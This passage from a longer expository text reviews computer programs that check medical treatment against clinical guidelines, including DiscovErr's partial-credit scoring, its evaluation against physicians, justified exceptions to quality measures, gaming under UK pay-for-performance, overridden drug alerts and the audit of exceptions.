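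Shahar and colleagues would compare five pairs: the prescribed and actual actions, the intended and actual plans, the guideline's and the physician's intentions for the patient's condition, and each of those intentions with the patient's actual condition. If each pair either matches or doesn't, there are 32 combinations, about ten of which are logically consistent. In one of these, the physician follows the guideline exactly but the patient doesn't improve. This may point to a complication or a poor guideline, and a checker that looks only at actions would miss it.

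Advani, Lo and Shahar (1998), in *Intention-based critiquing of guideline-oriented medical care*, used Asbru to build a tool for reviewing past care. According to Bragaglia and colleagues, the tool also tests whether an institution's preferences and policies can explain a departure from the guideline, so, like GLARE, it has a second source of possible justifications. *Medical quality assessment by scoring adherence to guideline intentions* later presented a method for turning comparisons between care and guidelines into consistent scores.

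However, an intention can be too loose. A large overdose of insulin would also prevent high blood sugar, so the guideline's author must record a second intention to avoid low blood sugar, and more for any other harm a physician might cause while pursuing the goal. Guidelines often leave their intentions unstated, so whoever encodes one may have to guess them. *Applying intention-based guidelines for critiquing* (2006) describes an attempt to solve this problem by extracting intentions with the help of a reference work on drug treatment.

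### Breast cancer records and model checking

These papers on GLARE and Asbru rely mainly on worked examples and artificial models, but Groot, Hommersom and colleagues used records of real patients in *Using model checking for critiquing based on clinical guidelines* (2009). Engineers developed *model checking* for hardware and software. A program searches every possible path through a model of a system to determine whether a given property holds. Groot and colleagues modeled the 2002 Dutch breast cancer guideline, with each path representing a course of treatment that the guideline allows. The program then searched for a path that contained the patient's actual treatment.

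One patient had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Her surgeons removed a sentinel node, the lymph node that a spreading cancer would probably reach first, and then performed breast-conserving therapy. No path in the model contained these two steps in this order. To find out why, Groot and colleagues tested each step separately. Each was possible by itself, so the mismatch came from the combination or the order.

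The records came from a Dutch cancer registry and covered patients treated between January 2003 and June 2004. Each record had 269 variables. The registry and the guideline used such different terms that medical experts had to translate the cases by hand. Groot and colleagues checked seven fairly typical cases, and all seven departed from the guideline in some way. In three cases, the guideline's 2004 revision explained some of the differences.

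Seven cases are too few to estimate how often Dutch physicians departed from the guideline, and they don't show that any of these patients received poor care. The three cases that fit the revision are more informative, because those physicians may already have known the evidence that later changed the guideline. If so, a checker using the older version would have flagged them for following newer evidence. The registry didn't record their reasons, though, so they may have had other ones.

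A second case, from an Australian teaching collection, had more clinical detail. The patient had invasive cancer, and her surgeons performed a sentinel node biopsy, removed the breast and cleared the lymph nodes from the armpit. The program found that the guideline allowed every pair of these procedures for her except the biopsy with the armpit clearance. Her case was unusual because the armpit node was clean but a node near the breastbone contained cancer. The model also assumed that a patient's findings stay the same throughout treatment. That assumption fits poorly with a biopsy, which surgeons perform to obtain a new finding.

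A mismatch can also mean that the record is wrong. Groot and colleagues give the example of hormone therapy for a tumor recorded as having no hormone receptors, when the guideline reserves it for tumors that have them. Either the patient received a treatment that could not help her, or someone entered the test result incorrectly. The program reports both possibilities, and a person has to check the laboratory report to find out which is true.

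## DiscovErr: checking diabetes treatment over time against a guideline

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and blood sugar stays too high. Over many years of treatment, a physician orders a test every few months and raises a dose or adds a drug if the result is poor. Each step can be correct and still come half a year late. GLARE could detect a missed time limit, but it counted one discrepancy whether the delay was a day or a year.

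DiscovErr, a program from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, gives partial credit for late or incomplete care. It began as Hatsek's doctoral thesis, *A Knowledge-Based Assessment of Compliance to the Longitudinal Application of Clinical Guidelines* (2015), supervised by Yuval Shahar, one of the designers of Asbru. Hatsek, Hochberg and colleagues describe the method and a test on real patients' records in *Design of a bi-directional methodology for automated assessment of compliance* (2024). They translated the American Diabetes Association's guideline into Asbru, including its intentions as well as its actions.

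### Down from the guideline and up from the record

DiscovErr first goes through the guideline part by part, searching the patient's record for the periods when each part's starting conditions, stopping conditions and intended outcomes held. One starting condition for the diabetes guideline is a hemoglobin A1c (HbA1c) above 6.5 percent. This blood test reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. A plan inside a larger plan inherits the larger plan's conditions, so a plan for diabetes in pregnancy applies only while the patient has diabetes and is pregnant.

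The program then works up from the record, going through the tests and prescriptions in date order and listing every recommendation that each entry might serve. An HbA1c test, for example, could be a screening test or a routine check on a patient already diagnosed. The program uses the periods found on the way down to determine which of these the guideline called for at the time.

If several explanations remain, DiscovErr scores each one and keeps the best. The score averages how clearly the guideline applied on that date, how specific the entry is to that guideline and, for expected steps, how well the timing fits. Because timing counts, explanations that make an action look prompt tend to score higher. Like TraumaTIQ, DiscovErr therefore gives physicians the benefit of the doubt, though to a lesser degree, and both programs can credit them with a purpose they never had. But if no guideline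 in its library involves a drug, such as lithium for bipolar disorder, DiscovErr leaves the prescription unexplained.

The program goes through the timeline once more to find recommended actions with no matching entry. It can't detect these omissions in either direction, because working top-down it checks only conditions and outcomes, and working bottom-up it checks only entries that exist.

### Partial credit

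A simple quality measure for diabetes care counts the patients whose LDL cholesterol is below 100. A physician whose 50 patients are all at 106 scores zero. Hatsek and colleagues expected physicians to distrust such a result, so DiscovErr scores how close the patient's data come to meeting each condition in the guideline.

Hatsek and Shahar (2021), in *A Methodology for Bi-Directional Knowledge-Based Assessment of Compliance to Continuous Application*, show how this works with blood pressure. A builder sets a limit and the largest distance from it that still earns credit. For a value that misses the limit,

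score = 1 − (distance from the limit ÷ largest distance that earns credit)

Suppose the condition is a systolic pressure above 140, with partial credit for values up to 10 below that. A pressure of 139 scores 0.9, 135 scores 0.5, and 130 scores 0. If a second condition is a diastolic pressure above 90, with the same allowance, a reading of 86 scores 0.6. When the guideline requires either condition, the program takes the higher score, so a patient at 139/86 gets 0.9. When it requires both, the program takes the lower score, 0.6. If one reading is missing, the program can still score a rule that requires either condition, but not one that requires both.

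The builder also chooses the shape of the curve. For the cholesterol example, Hatsek and Shahar suggest that 106 might score 0.88 or 0.93, and that anything from 130 up should score 0. A straight line between 100 and 130 would give 106 a score of 0.80. Since the choice of curve alone can change the score this much, differences of this size between two physicians' scores may mean little.

The same method works for timing. *Supporting the Episodic Application of Clinical Guidelines over Significant Time Periods* (Ben Shahar, Shahar and colleagues, 2024) describes e-Picard, a successor to DiscovErr for hospitals where staff consult the program only now and then. Insulin given within 40 minutes after a meal gets full credit. The credit then falls evenly to zero at 60 minutes, so a dose at 57 minutes scores 0.15.

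### A late dose change

Suppose a woman takes 1,000 milligrams a day of metformin, a common diabetes drug. On March 1 her HbA1c is 8.2 percent, above her target of 7. Her physician raises the dose to 2,000 milligrams on May 15, 75 days later. Assume DiscovErr's builders gave full credit for a dose increase within 30 days and none after 90.

1. Working down, the program finds that her HbA1c was above the target from March 1, so an increase was due.
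2. Working up, it reaches the prescription of May 15, recognizes a higher dose and links it to that recommendation.
3. It scores the timing: (90 − 75) ÷ (90 − 30) = 0.25.
4. It comments that the step came too late.

If the physician had raised the dose on April 1, after 31 days, the score would have been 0.98. Both dates would have failed a yes-or-no check with a 30-day limit.

If the physician had never raised the dose, DiscovErr would have checked for two common reasons before commenting: the patient was already on the highest dose, or she was not taking her tablets. The program could detect the latter because its data included purchases as well as prescriptions. In that case, it would have recommended helping her take the drug she had already been prescribed.

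Other good reasons need their own entries in the knowledge base. If she had been on a short course of steroids, which raise blood sugar, her physician might sensibly have waited for the course to end. Without an entry for this, the program could still have flagged the increase as late.

The score also measures distance from a limit, not harm. Two extra months at an HbA1c of 8.2 percent usually matter much less than two months without insulin for a newly diagnosed patient with an HbA1c above 10 percent and very high blood glucose. DiscovErr found such a case of missing insulin in the test. TraumaTIQ addressed this difference more directly with its crude estimates of harm.

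A University of Alabama program that checks treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, illustrates another difficulty, which is deciding when to start timing treatment. In *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?*, Tripathi, Roy and colleagues (2026) argue that a patient treated at 62 minutes is hardly different from one treated at 58. Their program gives antibiotics a score of 1 within an hour, 0.61 at 90 minutes and 0.13 at two hours. Across 2,438 sepsis episodes, the average score for antibiotic timing was only 0.24.

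But many of these patients had received antibiotics before the recorded onset of sepsis, and the program penalized this early treatment, so the low average is partly due to an error in the starting time. Patients with high overall scores had shorter stays in intensive care than those with low scores (3.8 days against 5.1), yet the correlation between score and length of stay was −0.026, close to zero. Partial credit makes a checker fairer near the limit, but somebody still has to show that higher scores go with better results for patients.

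### The test against three physicians

Hatsek and colleagues randomly selected 10 patients from about 2,000 in the database of a large Israeli health insurer. The records covered an average of 5.23 years per patient and held 1,584 entries in total, such as test results and prescriptions. Two diabetes experts and an experienced family physician reviewed the records without seeing DiscovErr's comments, taking an average of 27 minutes per patient.

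The physicians made 329 comments on compliance with the parts of the guideline in the program. The largest group, 118, concerned late actions, and another 59 concerned missing ones. Not all were criticisms, since 61 confirmed that an action was on time. After merging comments that made the same point, the researchers had 181 separate issues:

| Physicians who raised the issue | Issues | Also raised by DiscovErr |
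|---|---|---|
| All three | 50 | 49 (98%) |
| Two | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| One | 83 | 55 (66%) |

*Completeness* is the share of the relevant comments that a reviewer made, and *correctness* is the share of a reviewer's comments that were right. To measure DiscovErr's completeness, Hatsek and colleagues used the 98 issues that at least two physicians had raised. The program found 89 of them, or 91 percent.

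The two diabetes experts then judged 172 of the program's 279 comments. They covered all 114 comments on drugs but ran short of time and judged only 58 of the 165 on tests and monitoring. Both experts called 139 of the 172 comments correct (81 percent). For another 17, one expert said correct and the other said partly correct. Including these raises the share to 91 percent. Both experts rejected six comments.

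| Reviewer | Comments | Completeness | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscovErr | 279 | 91% | 91% |
| Diabetes expert 1 | 86 | 75% | 99% |
| Diabetes expert 2 | 118 | 60% | 91% |
| Family physician | 125 | 55% | 88% |

On these figures, Hatsek and colleagues rank the program first in completeness and second in correctness, but they measured the physicians differently from the program. A physician's completeness is the share of 156 accepted DiscovErr comments that the physician had also made. Since those comments are all the program's own, it would score 100 percent by the same measure. A physician's correctness is the share of the physician's comments that someone else, including DiscovErr, had also made. A comment that nobody else made therefore lowers the score, though it may be a correct one that the others missed. If DiscovErr's comments are excluded from this comparison, the three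 figures fall to 86, 70 and 71 percent.

DiscovErr and the physicians can be roughly compared by the share of the 181 issues each raised. DiscovErr raised 144 (80 percent), the family physician about 69 percent, diabetes expert 2 about 65 percent and diabetes expert 1 about 48 percent. The physicians' order is the reverse of the published one, so the published ranking among them means little. DiscovErr still comes first, even though the list is made up of the physicians' own comments.

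DiscovErr did better than the physicians because many of the problems were gaps between entries, and it calculated every gap, as HyperCritic did. The physicians had to notice the gaps on a graph, in records that each held about 158 entries spread over five years. They had a display made for the study, and said the task would have been almost impossible with their usual clinic software.

The comparison also left out 52 of the physicians' comments. Of these, 21 were about guidelines or sections the program did not contain, and 31 were insights not directly about compliance. DiscovErr was thus more complete within the guideline it had, but the test shows much less about problems outside it.

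The test had two limitations. One of the expert physicians had helped to check and extend the formal guideline, so the program and the reviewers were not fully independent. Hatsek and colleagues also cite the 2014 edition of the guideline, although the patients were treated from 2002 to 2007. This has little effect on the comparison between the program and the reviewers, since both used the same guideline, but it may have been unfair to the physicians who treated the patients.

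More recent results come from e-Picard. In *Integrating retrospective quality assessment with real-time guideline application* (2026), Ben Shahar, Shahar and colleagues report that it was at least 99 percent correct on the records of 43 patients with pressure ulcers and 82 with diabetes. In a simulation of its use on 1,000 diabetes records, adherence rose from about 15 percent to between 60 and 87 percent. The simulation assumed that staff would follow every recommendation, which the practitioners who reviewed HyperCritic's comments would not have done.

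### What 171 out of 172 means

The two diabetes experts agreed, fully or partly, in their verdicts on 171 of the 172 comments (99.4 percent). This figure measures agreement between the experts, not the program's accuracy. It includes the six comments that both experts rejected, and it would have been 100 percent if they had rejected all 172.

The figure is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the comments were good. One expert called 84 percent correct and 5 percent incorrect, and the other 88 and 5 percent. If they had given out these verdicts at random, one would have said "correct" and the other "incorrect" for

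0.84 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.88 = 0.086

or about 9 percent of the comments. They would therefore have agreed fully or partly on about 91 percent by chance. The weighted kappa, which counts a partial disagreement as half a full one, was 0.61. That is good agreement, but far from perfect.

The experts also judged whether each comment raised an important issue, regardless of whether it was correct. Both considered the issue important in 153 comments, or 89 percent. Kappa for these judgments was only 0.37, partly because the experts chose "less important" so rarely that a few disagreements had a large effect on it.

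### Finding a problem and judging one

When the three physicians wrote their own comments, 83 of the 181 issues were raised by only one physician each. Yet the two experts seldom disagreed about the program's comments. To write a comment, a reviewer has to notice the problem among 158 entries, think it worth mentioning and have time to type it, so a reviewer who omits it may have missed it. To judge a comment, the experts had only to check one statement, with the relevant graph and part of the guideline on the screen. Judging the comments took them 9.5 minutes per patient.

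Klopotowska, Wierenga and colleagues (2013), in *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, found a similar gap. A physician and a pharmacist separately searched the charts of 250 patients for harm from drugs, then discussed every event either had found. They accepted 118 events. Both had found 58 of these, and only one of them had found each of the other 60. Their training differed, which probably explains some of the gap.

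A ready-made comment may also sway the people who judge it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 online workers labeled quotations by theme. Those who saw a language model's suggestions largely adopted them, and the model then scored better against the resulting labels. The effect looks smaller in two other studies. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, agreement was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech, it was 0.59 with a model's hints and 0.57 without. None of these studies involved physicians checking a guideline. Hatsek's group could have measured the effect by mixing deliberately wrong comments in with the program's.

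Seeing the same comments does not guarantee agreement, though. HyperCritic's panel also judged a shared list but agreed much less. Those physicians had no guideline that most of them accepted, whereas DiscovErr's reviewers judged whether each comment was correct according to one guideline they all knew. This probably explains much of their agreement. Their agreement was therefore about what the guideline required. Both experts could accept that it called for more metformin in March and still disagree about whether this woman needed it. Hatsek and colleagues did not measure whether the experts agreed on the best treatment.

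## When departing from the guideline was the right decision

When a checker reports a departure from a guideline, the physician may have made a mistake or may have had a good reason. To find out how often physicians had a good reason, someone has to collect the departures, learn why the physicians made them, and have informed reviewers judge each one. Collecting them is by far the easiest part, and some studies do only that.

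### Counting departures

HT-ATTENDING, Perry Miller's program for high blood pressure, later became HT-ADVISOR, which helped physicians choose drugs for the condition. In *Assessing Practice Conformance for Hypertension Management Using an Expert System*, Clyman, Black and Miller (1989) used the program to assess whether treatment conformed to practice guidelines. This second use was sensible, because a program that can judge one patient's treatment can also judge a whole clinic's. But the builders had developed the guidelines while constructing the program, so a departure from them showed that a physician disagreed with the builders. Whether the departure was also a mistake depended on the physician's reason.

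Medical reasons can account for a large share of departures from a guideline. Canadian guidelines once recommended thiazide diuretics and beta blockers as the first treatment for high blood pressure. Among patients who started on a different drug, 43 percent had a documented contraindication to the recommended ones. For the other 57 percent, physicians may have had a reason they did not record. *Measuring Adherence to Practice Guidelines for the Management of Hypertension* (2004), a review of the literature, concludes that most studies of adherence have flaws that might make physicians look less adherent than they are. It recommends that reviewers use their overall judgment of a case as well as fixed criteria.

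The same number of departures can therefore reflect very different standards of care. In Austria, researchers checked 1,224 quality indicators for 501 patients of 58 general practitioners. Treatment did not follow the guideline in 16.8 percent of the checks, according to *Patient and physician related factors of adherence to evidence based guidelines*. The physicians went wrong in about 15 percent of the checks if one in ten of those departures was justified, but in less than 2 percent if nine in ten were.

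### Colleagues review 614 exceptions

Stephen Persell and colleagues at Northwestern University in Chicago took all three steps. At one center, the electronic record alerted physicians when a patient's care seemed to fall short of any of 16 quality measures, which are guideline recommendations turned into yes-or-no criteria. The measures covered coronary heart disease, heart failure, diabetes and preventive services. A physician who thought a measure did not apply could record an exception with a reason. A panel of other physicians then judged the reasons.

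Physicians recorded 650 exceptions in seven months of 2008, as Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) reports. In 36 of them they gave no medical reason. The panel judged the other 614 as follows (the published percentages imply the approximate sizes of some groups):

| Field | Exceptions judged | Appropriate | Inappropriate | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
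| Coronary heart disease | about 101 | 83% | 7 | 10 |
| Heart failure | about 84 | 98% | 0 | 2 |
| Diabetes | about 93 | 81% | 10 | 8 |
| Preventive services | 336 | 99% | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 614 | 94% | 19 | 20 |

The overall figure is as high as 94 percent largely because preventive services made up more than half of the exceptions. For coronary disease and diabetes, the panel clearly approved only about four in five. Perhaps the reasons for omitting a preventive test are simpler. A woman without a cervix doesn't need cervical screening, but the right drug for a patient with diabetes and several other illnesses is often a matter of opinion.

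The 94 percent figure also covers only departures for which a physician recorded a medical reason. A physician who had forgotten a test could order it on seeing the alert, or ignore the alert, and the panel would not have seen the departure in either case. The justified share of all flagged departures was therefore probably lower. Even among recorded exceptions, the justified share falls to 88 percent if the 36 without a medical reason count as unjustified.

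In 78 of the 650 exceptions, the physician reported that the patient did not have the disease that had set off the alert. Cardiovascular Business' *AIM* reports that reviewers disagreed with the physician about 10 percent of the time and were uncertain in another 3 percent. In most of these cases, then, the physician had not departed from the guideline. The program had applied a recommendation to a patient it was not meant for, probably because of a wrong or outdated entry in the record.

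Recorded reasons also let reviewers find false beliefs, which Persell and colleagues considered one of the main benefits of the review. Suppose a physician notes that a patient should not have a flu shot because it would give him the flu, which the injected vaccine cannot do. A checker that tests only the action would report a missing vaccination, and that could be an oversight. A reviewer who reads the note can see the false causal claim, and the physician will probably act on it again with the next patient.

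But the review took a lot of time for what it achieved. Physicians changed their treatment in 8 of the 19 inappropriate cases after hearing from the panel, and in 2 of 12 uncertain ones. That is one change for every 65 exceptions reviewed. Reviewing each exception took just under five minutes, so each change required about five hours of reviewer time. Global Family Doctor concludes that less review would be appropriate, at least where physicians have no money at stake.

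### When an exception raises a practice's income

British general practitioners did have money at stake. In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a *pay-for-performance* scheme that paid practices more if more of their patients met targets. About a quarter of a general practitioner's pay came to depend on 136 indicators, such as blood pressure control in patients with hypertension. Practices could "except" a patient, which meant removing them from the calculation, if the patient refused treatment, could not take the drug, had only just joined the practice or needed a service that wasn't available.

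Suppose a practice has 100 patients with diabetes and 72 of them meet the target for blood sugar. If it excepts 10 of the other 28, its result rises from 72 percent to

72 ÷ (100 − 10) = 80 percent

No patient is any healthier, and the result is the same whether the ten reasons are true or invented.

A scheme could instead count a justified exception as good care, which would give this practice 82 percent. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care*, a Japanese paper, points out that removing such patients gives no credit to a physician who correctly recognized that the standard treatment was wrong for them. The objection is fair, but giving credit would also slightly increase the reward for inventing an exception.

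The best evidence that payment affects exceptions comes from a local scheme with tougher targets for cardiovascular disease than the national ones. Practices met more of the targets, but *Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* attributes the improvement mainly to their excepting more patients. The practices were not necessarily cheating, since reaching a lower blood pressure takes more drugs, and more patients will refuse those drugs or tolerate them badly. Still, anyone who looked only at the targets would have thought care had improved much more than it had.

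*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* found that practices that left the national scheme tended to have lower exception rates than those that stayed. We would expect this if practices had recorded some exceptions for the money. But a practice that earns nothing by recording an exception may also stop recording legitimate ones, and the study's data could not show whether any exception was clinically justified.

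*The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, which brings together earlier reviews, concludes that general practitioners could game the process. It adds that patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excepted, and that these patients were more likely to die in the following year. A good physician might well spare a patient in the last year of life a strict cholesterol target. But neglect of difficult patients would produce much the same pattern, so this evidence can't show whether the exceptions were justified.

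*Combining QOF data with the care bundle approach* maintains that nobody had substantiated the concerns about gaming, and that exceptions were few and consistent across practices. Exceptions were few, with a median rate of 2.7 percent among English practices in 2008–9, but rates varied widely between practices. The evidence as a whole suggests that payment increases the number of exceptions, but it doesn't show how many of the extra ones are false. To find out, reviewers would have to judge individual exceptions, as Persell's panel did, in practices that profit from them.

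### Overridden drug alerts

Prescribing programs produce far more departures. When a physician orders a drug, the program checks the order against the patient's allergies, other drugs and test results, and displays an alert if it detects a danger. The physician can usually override the alert. Override rates can exceed 90 percent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

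Such a rate could mean that physicians are careless or that most alerts are wrong, so researchers have had reviewers read patients' charts and decide whether each override was right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) is a systematic review of these studies.

How often physicians are right to override an alert depends on its type, because some alerts fit the patient much better than others. Overriding an allergy alert is usually right, since the alert may stem from an entry about nausea years ago and the patient may have taken the drug since without trouble. Many pairs of interacting drugs are safe if someone monitors the patient, so whether it was right to override an interaction alert depends on what the physician did next. Physicians have fewer good reasons to ignore an alert that compares a dose with yesterday's kidney test.

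A physician's habits can hide these differences. Suppose an allergy alert and a kidney alert each appear 100 times, and physicians dismiss 90 of each without reading them. If 95 percent of the allergy alerts and 40 percent of the kidney alerts are false, then about 95 percent of the allergy overrides and 40 percent of the kidney overrides will turn out to be appropriate. The physicians behaved identically in both cases, so the difference comes from the quality of the alerts rather than the physicians' judgment. A physician can therefore be right to override an alert without having had a reason. The habit is dangerous because the physician will also dismiss the alert that could have prevented harm.

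Some alerts misfire because they are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they had completed it. Another prompted physicians to check a new patient's home medications, and appeared if they opened the list before the pharmacists had finished their part. Overriding either alert was reasonable, and training the staff would not have lowered the override rate.

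How physicians respond to an alert also depends on how hard it is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports on a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts stopped 97 percent of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54 percent, and reminders stopped 1 percent. The hospital had downgraded objections to a drug's indication, the condition it was meant to treat, to reminders. These objections come closest to checking the physician's reasons.

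### Reasons from a list and reasons in free text

When a program requires a reason for an override, the options it offers partly determine the answer. One alert recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and physicians overrode it 742 times, or 59.6 percent. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* gives the reasons they selected:

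| Reason selected | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Will repeat the blood pressure measurement | 283 |
| Will review the chart | 188 |
| Will discuss with the patient | 179 |
| Will order a different dose | 11 |
| Other | 81 |

The first three reasons account for 88 percent of the overrides. In all three, the physician promises to do something but gives no fact about the patient that would make the recommendation wrong. A reviewer could check the first promise by looking for a second blood pressure reading, but a physician can review a chart without leaving any sign of having thought about it.

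The list of reasons had no option for a patient who could not tolerate the drug. The 98 comments that physicians typed included that reason, as well as disagreement with the recommendation and the view that another physician should handle the matter. An analyst who counted only the selected reasons would have concluded that intolerance rarely mattered.

A free-text field lets physicians give good reasons that the builders did not foresee, such as a wedding the next day, but it also accepts any reason that sounds plausible. "Patient declined" takes two words, fits almost every recommendation, and is hard to disprove. If a program accepts every typed reason, a physician who forgot the test can pass in the same way as one who discussed it for ten minutes.

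A checker can accept free text without trusting all of it. If a physician types "stopped the ACE inhibitor because of cough", a reviewer can verify that the patient took the drug, that the cough began afterwards, and that the prescription ended. Only the judgment that the drug caused the cough remains open to dispute. If the explanation is too vague to check, the reviewer has good reason to ask the physician for more detail.

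### What a reviewer can verify

The reasons for departing from a guideline fall into six rough groups. They differ a good deal in how much a reviewer can confirm without asking the physician:

| Reason | What a reviewer can look up | What rests on the physician's word |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindication | Allergy, test result or diagnosis | How severe an unrecorded reaction was |
| Another illness | The diagnosis and its treatment | Why it mattered more than the guideline's treatment |
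| Patient's choice | A signed refusal, or a prescription the patient never collected | What the physician explained beforehand |
| Local resources | Waiting lists, drug stocks and staff schedules, usually outside the patient's record | Whether the physician looked for an alternative |
| Outdated guideline | Dates of the guideline and of newer evidence | Whether the physician had that evidence in mind |
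| Plain error | A wrong dose, a missed test or a wrong entry in the record | Whether it was a slip or a false belief |

Physicians seldom give the last of these as a reason, so a reviewer has to infer it when the other reasons don't explain the departure. The error may also be in the record or the program, as with the patients in Chicago who didn't have the disease that triggered the alert.

Computers can confirm many contraindications and other illnesses. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* compared how a program and human chart reviewers decided which pneumonia patients to exclude from a quality measure. The program was generally accurate but did worse at judging whether a patient was clinically stable, a criterion its builders had simplified to make it easier for hospitals to use.

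In the British scheme, however, contraindications made up only 18.7 percent of exceptions in 2008–9. Logistical reasons made up 40.6 percent, and some of these can be checked, since a registration date can prove that a patient is new to the practice. Patients' refusals made up another 30.1 percent. Most records can't prove that a patient understood a treatment before declining it, so these exceptions rested largely on the practice's word unless someone asked the patients.

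Asking physicians for missing facts may help less than expected. In *Simulating an integrated critiquing system* (1998), Kuilboer, van der Lei and colleagues asked general practitioners for more information, found that the answers led to few changes, and decided to build a system that did not ask questions. Yet in van der Lei's earlier study, the practitioner's explanations showed that the internist had misunderstood him in ten cases. Those explanations may have helped more because the practitioner chose what to discuss. A reviewer can request a potassium result, but would hardly think to ask whether a relative had recently died of a rare disease.

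Even a verified reason may not justify the departure. A patient may have had a mild headache on a drug ten years ago, and the drug may still be the best one for her. GLARE's later version had this problem when it accepted any treatment under another rule as an excuse for a delay. The reviewer has to weigh the reason against what the patient loses by going without the recommended treatment, and reviewers with the same facts can disagree about that.

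### Auditing exceptions

If exceptions are mostly honest but some people profit from false ones, a natural compromise is to accept them all and audit a random sample. The UK scheme let practices exempt an unlimited number of patients. It had inspections, but *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* describes them as not comprehensive and of unknown effectiveness. *Impact of 'Stretch' Targets for Cardiovascular Disease Management* calls for measures against rising exception rates, but notes that active monitoring adds to costs and that an appropriate rate is notoriously hard to define.

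A random audit avoids the need to define a rate, because the auditor judges individual cases. It works well against frequent abuse and poorly against rare mistakes. Suppose a practice records 50 exceptions and an auditor examines 10 of them at random. If 10 of the 50 are false, the chance that the sample contains at least one is 92 percent. If only 2 are false, the chance is

1 − (40/50 × 39/49) = 0.36

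or 36 percent. The audit would probably catch a practice that invents exceptions routinely, and would miss most practices in which one physician holds a mistaken belief about one drug.

Auditors should concentrate on the kinds of cases where mistakes are common. In Chicago, 17 of the 19 inappropriate exceptions concerned coronary disease or diabetes, and the panel could have found those 17 by reviewing fewer than 200 exceptions instead of 614. Cardiovascular Business reports that the researchers suggested skipping review for measures where inappropriate exceptions were rare. That makes sense when physicians gain nothing from an exception. If they are paid by results, they will soon learn which measures nobody reviews, so it would still be worth checking a small random sample of exceptions to those measures.

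These calculations assume that an auditor can recognize a false exception. In *Process and Outcome*, Dickinson and Gehlbach (1978) studied the records of 87 patients with high blood pressure and found that two auditors agreed completely in only 29 percent of cases. Physicians' performance scores also did not correlate significantly with how far their patients' blood pressure fell. *Health Care Quality*, a summary of research for a US government agency, reports that nurses and physicians who reviewed the same records agreed about the quality of care only a little more often than chance. Auditors of exceptions may well agree more often, because judging one stated reason is a narrower task than judging a whole record. An audit program would have to measure their agreement before it penalized anyone.

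Since 2021, hospitals in Israel have been able to appeal to the Ministry of Health to exclude a patient from a quality indicator, for example because the patient refused a procedure or arrived too late for it. The hospital justifies each appeal in writing, and the ministry decides whether to accept it. In *From exception to insight* (2026), Awawdi, Maoz and colleagues interviewed ten of the hospital managers who prepare these appeals. Only one knew the ministry's guidelines well, and three believed there were none. Only two could describe how the ministry reached its decisions.

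Experienced managers told Awawdi and colleagues that over the years they had submitted more appeals and the ministry had accepted a larger share of them. One manager thought she had probably failed to submit some justified appeals early on because she lacked training. The managers may have become better at recognizing patients for whom the indicator was wrong, or better at writing what the ministry wanted to read. Having a second reviewer judge the same cases from the charts alone, without the hospital's justification, would help distinguish between these explanations.

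## What it costs to keep medical rules correct

An auditor who reviews exceptions assumes that the rule behind each alert was right and that the alert worked. Ensuring both takes work. People have to translate a guideline into rules that a computer can apply, and decide what the program should do where the guideline gives no advice. They then have to update the rules when medicine changes and make sure the rules still run. Translation is the most visible part of this work because the program can't exist without it. Maintenance is easier to neglect because a program that nobody maintains still produces comments.

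### From protocol to program

*Using a Domain Model to Drive an Interactive Knowledge Editing Tool* (Musen, Fagan and colleagues, 1986) reports that encoding ONCOCIN's lymphoma treatments took two years and about 800 hours of a cancer specialist's time, even with detailed written protocols to start from. Three breast cancer protocols took several more months, spent mostly on the usual cycle of programmers changing the knowledge base and specialists testing it. Van der Lei, in a chapter written with Musen, reports that commercial expert systems of the period typically needed 20 to 50 person-years.

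OPAL, the Stanford group's editor for new protocols, let physicians enter most of a protocol by filling in forms, without a programmer. To specify what to do when blood counts were low, the physician opened a form for one drug in one drug combination. The form had a row for each range of white cell counts and a column for each range of platelet counts. In each box, the physician picked an action from a menu, such as reducing the dose, withholding the drug or delaying treatment.

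Another form covers laboratory tests. A physician might use it to specify that methotrexate, a cancer drug, should be withheld if the patient's creatinine is above 1.5. OPAL turns this into a rule for ONCOCIN and adds conditions the physician didn't type, which limit the rule to methotrexate in a particular drug combination and protocol. It can infer these conditions from how the physician reached the form.

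The forms also made it harder to leave something out or give contradictory instructions. An empty box shows that something is missing, which a long list of rules does not. A new entry replaces the old one, so a physician can't leave two contradictory instructions in the same box.

OPAL could accept a new drug, but not a new kind of concept. If a protocol contained something the forms had no place for, a programmer still had to add it by hand. Musen and colleagues thought OPAL could greatly speed up the work because cancer protocols are so similar and entering them is so repetitive. The forms took effort to design, which is worthwhile at a center that runs dozens of protocols but would not be for a single guideline with an unusual structure.

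### One recommendation, several comments

Guidelines for general practice are less uniform than cancer protocols, and a checker needs more from them than the recommended treatment. The French project ASTI built a critiquing system that checks a general practitioner's prescription as the practitioner writes it. Its early versions worked out which drugs the guideline recommended for the patient and raised an alert if the prescription was not among them. They detected departures from the guideline well but could not explain what was wrong with the physician's choice, because they worked out the recommendations without using the prescription.

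Lamy, Ebrahiminia and colleagues (2010), in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*, describe the third version, which starts from the physician's choice. They use a simplified recommendation for early type 2 diabetes: prescribe metformin first, and an alpha-glucosidase inhibitor (AGI), which slows the digestion of starch, second. That one sentence leads to three different comments:

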